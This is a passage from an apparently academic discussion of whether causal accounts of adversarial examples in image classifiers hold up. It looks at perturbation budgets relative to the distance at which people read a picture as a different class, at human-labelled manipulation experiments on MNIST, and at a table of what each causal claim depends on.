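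In practice, the researchers first train a neural network to estimate C. They then search for a picture close to the original that the network assigns to the new class. They obtain the true response to this picture, add the picture to the training data with that response as its label, and retrain the network. Adversarial training instead keeps the old label without obtaining the true response to the changed picture.

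In the bar task, nearly 40 per cent of the manipulations failed in the first round and about 6 per cent failed after 20 rounds. The researchers also trained a manipulator for each MNIST digit, using answers from people recruited online. Over the rounds, the manipulations failed less often but became larger, because changing which digit a person sees requires changing whole strokes.

In the early rounds, many small changes altered the network's answer but not people's. These were ordinary sensitivity-based adversarial examples, and Chalupka and colleagues remark that one could view their procedure as training against them. The result supports testing models on small changes, since the network's decision boundary was closer to the pictures than people's was.

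The manipulator measures ε*(x) imperfectly. Its search finds only approximate solutions, so the true distance may be smaller. It also doesn't check that S has stayed the same, and relies on the change being small. The exact definition puts two pictures in different classes if the probability of the behaviour differs at all. The slight biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured would therefore count as changes of content, even though people still saw the same object. For digits, Chalupka and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people either always or never see the digit in question. Requiring 70 per cent agreement, as Tramèr and colleagues do, is more realistic.

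### Budgets below the class-change distance

A defender of the causal accounts can accept these objections and require only that ε stay below ε*(x). Then Ỹ = Y for every readable picture in the ball, so the fixed label in *CausalAdv* is correct whether content is a cause of the picture or a function of it.

Stutz and colleagues use the same condition to challenge a theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness must conflict. They object that the attacker in that argument may change the true class, so the altered inputs aren't valid adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues based their artificial task on the one in that argument, but they treat the change of class as the problem to study. Like Stutz and colleagues, they think a model shouldn't keep its answer after such a change.

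This defence works for most clear photographs at the usual budgets, though human tests found exceptions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It doesn't work for MNIST at 0.3, a budget that the *CausalAdv* experiments used. The right budget has to come from experiments with people, because no variable in the causal graph represents how far a picture can change before people read it differently.

A small budget ensures that a perturbation preserves the content, but the perturbation still may not be a change of style, because there may be no lighting, position or texture that could have produced the attacked picture.

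### What the causal claims depend on

The table separates claims that hold without norm balls from those that need a small enough budget and those that need other tests.

| Causal claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A network can learn to predict the class from style | No norm ball; researchers can test it by reversing the link between style and class |
| Changing only the style preserves the class | The right list of style variables, and content that remains visible |
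| A norm-bounded attack leaves content alone | A budget below ε*(x) |
| The old label is right for the attacked picture | A budget below ε*(x), unless the label refers to the original object |
| Higher robust accuracy means fewer wrong answers under attack | A budget below ε*(x) |
| A defence makes a model rely less on style | Tests with new lighting, positions or textures |
| A defence makes a model follow content | Tests with altered pictures that people assign to a new class |
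| Reliance on style is the origin of adversarial vulnerability | Tests that change this reliance and then measure robustness to norm-bounded attacks |

Stutz and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the test in the last row. They rendered images of letters and chose each letter's position, size, slant and rotation at random, so any association between these factors and the letter in the training sample was due to chance. Networks trained on these images were still vulnerable to norm-bounded attacks. Adversarial vulnerability therefore doesn't require an association in the data between these factors and the class.

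*CausalAdv* attributes adversarial vulnerability to a subtler association, which exists only if the picture leaves some doubt about its content. Most rendered letters probably leave very little doubt, though a defender of this explanation could reply that the networks extract only part of what a picture shows. To test this reply, researchers would have to measure how much a network's output depends on position or rotation, reduce that dependence, and see whether norm-bounded attacks then succeed less often.
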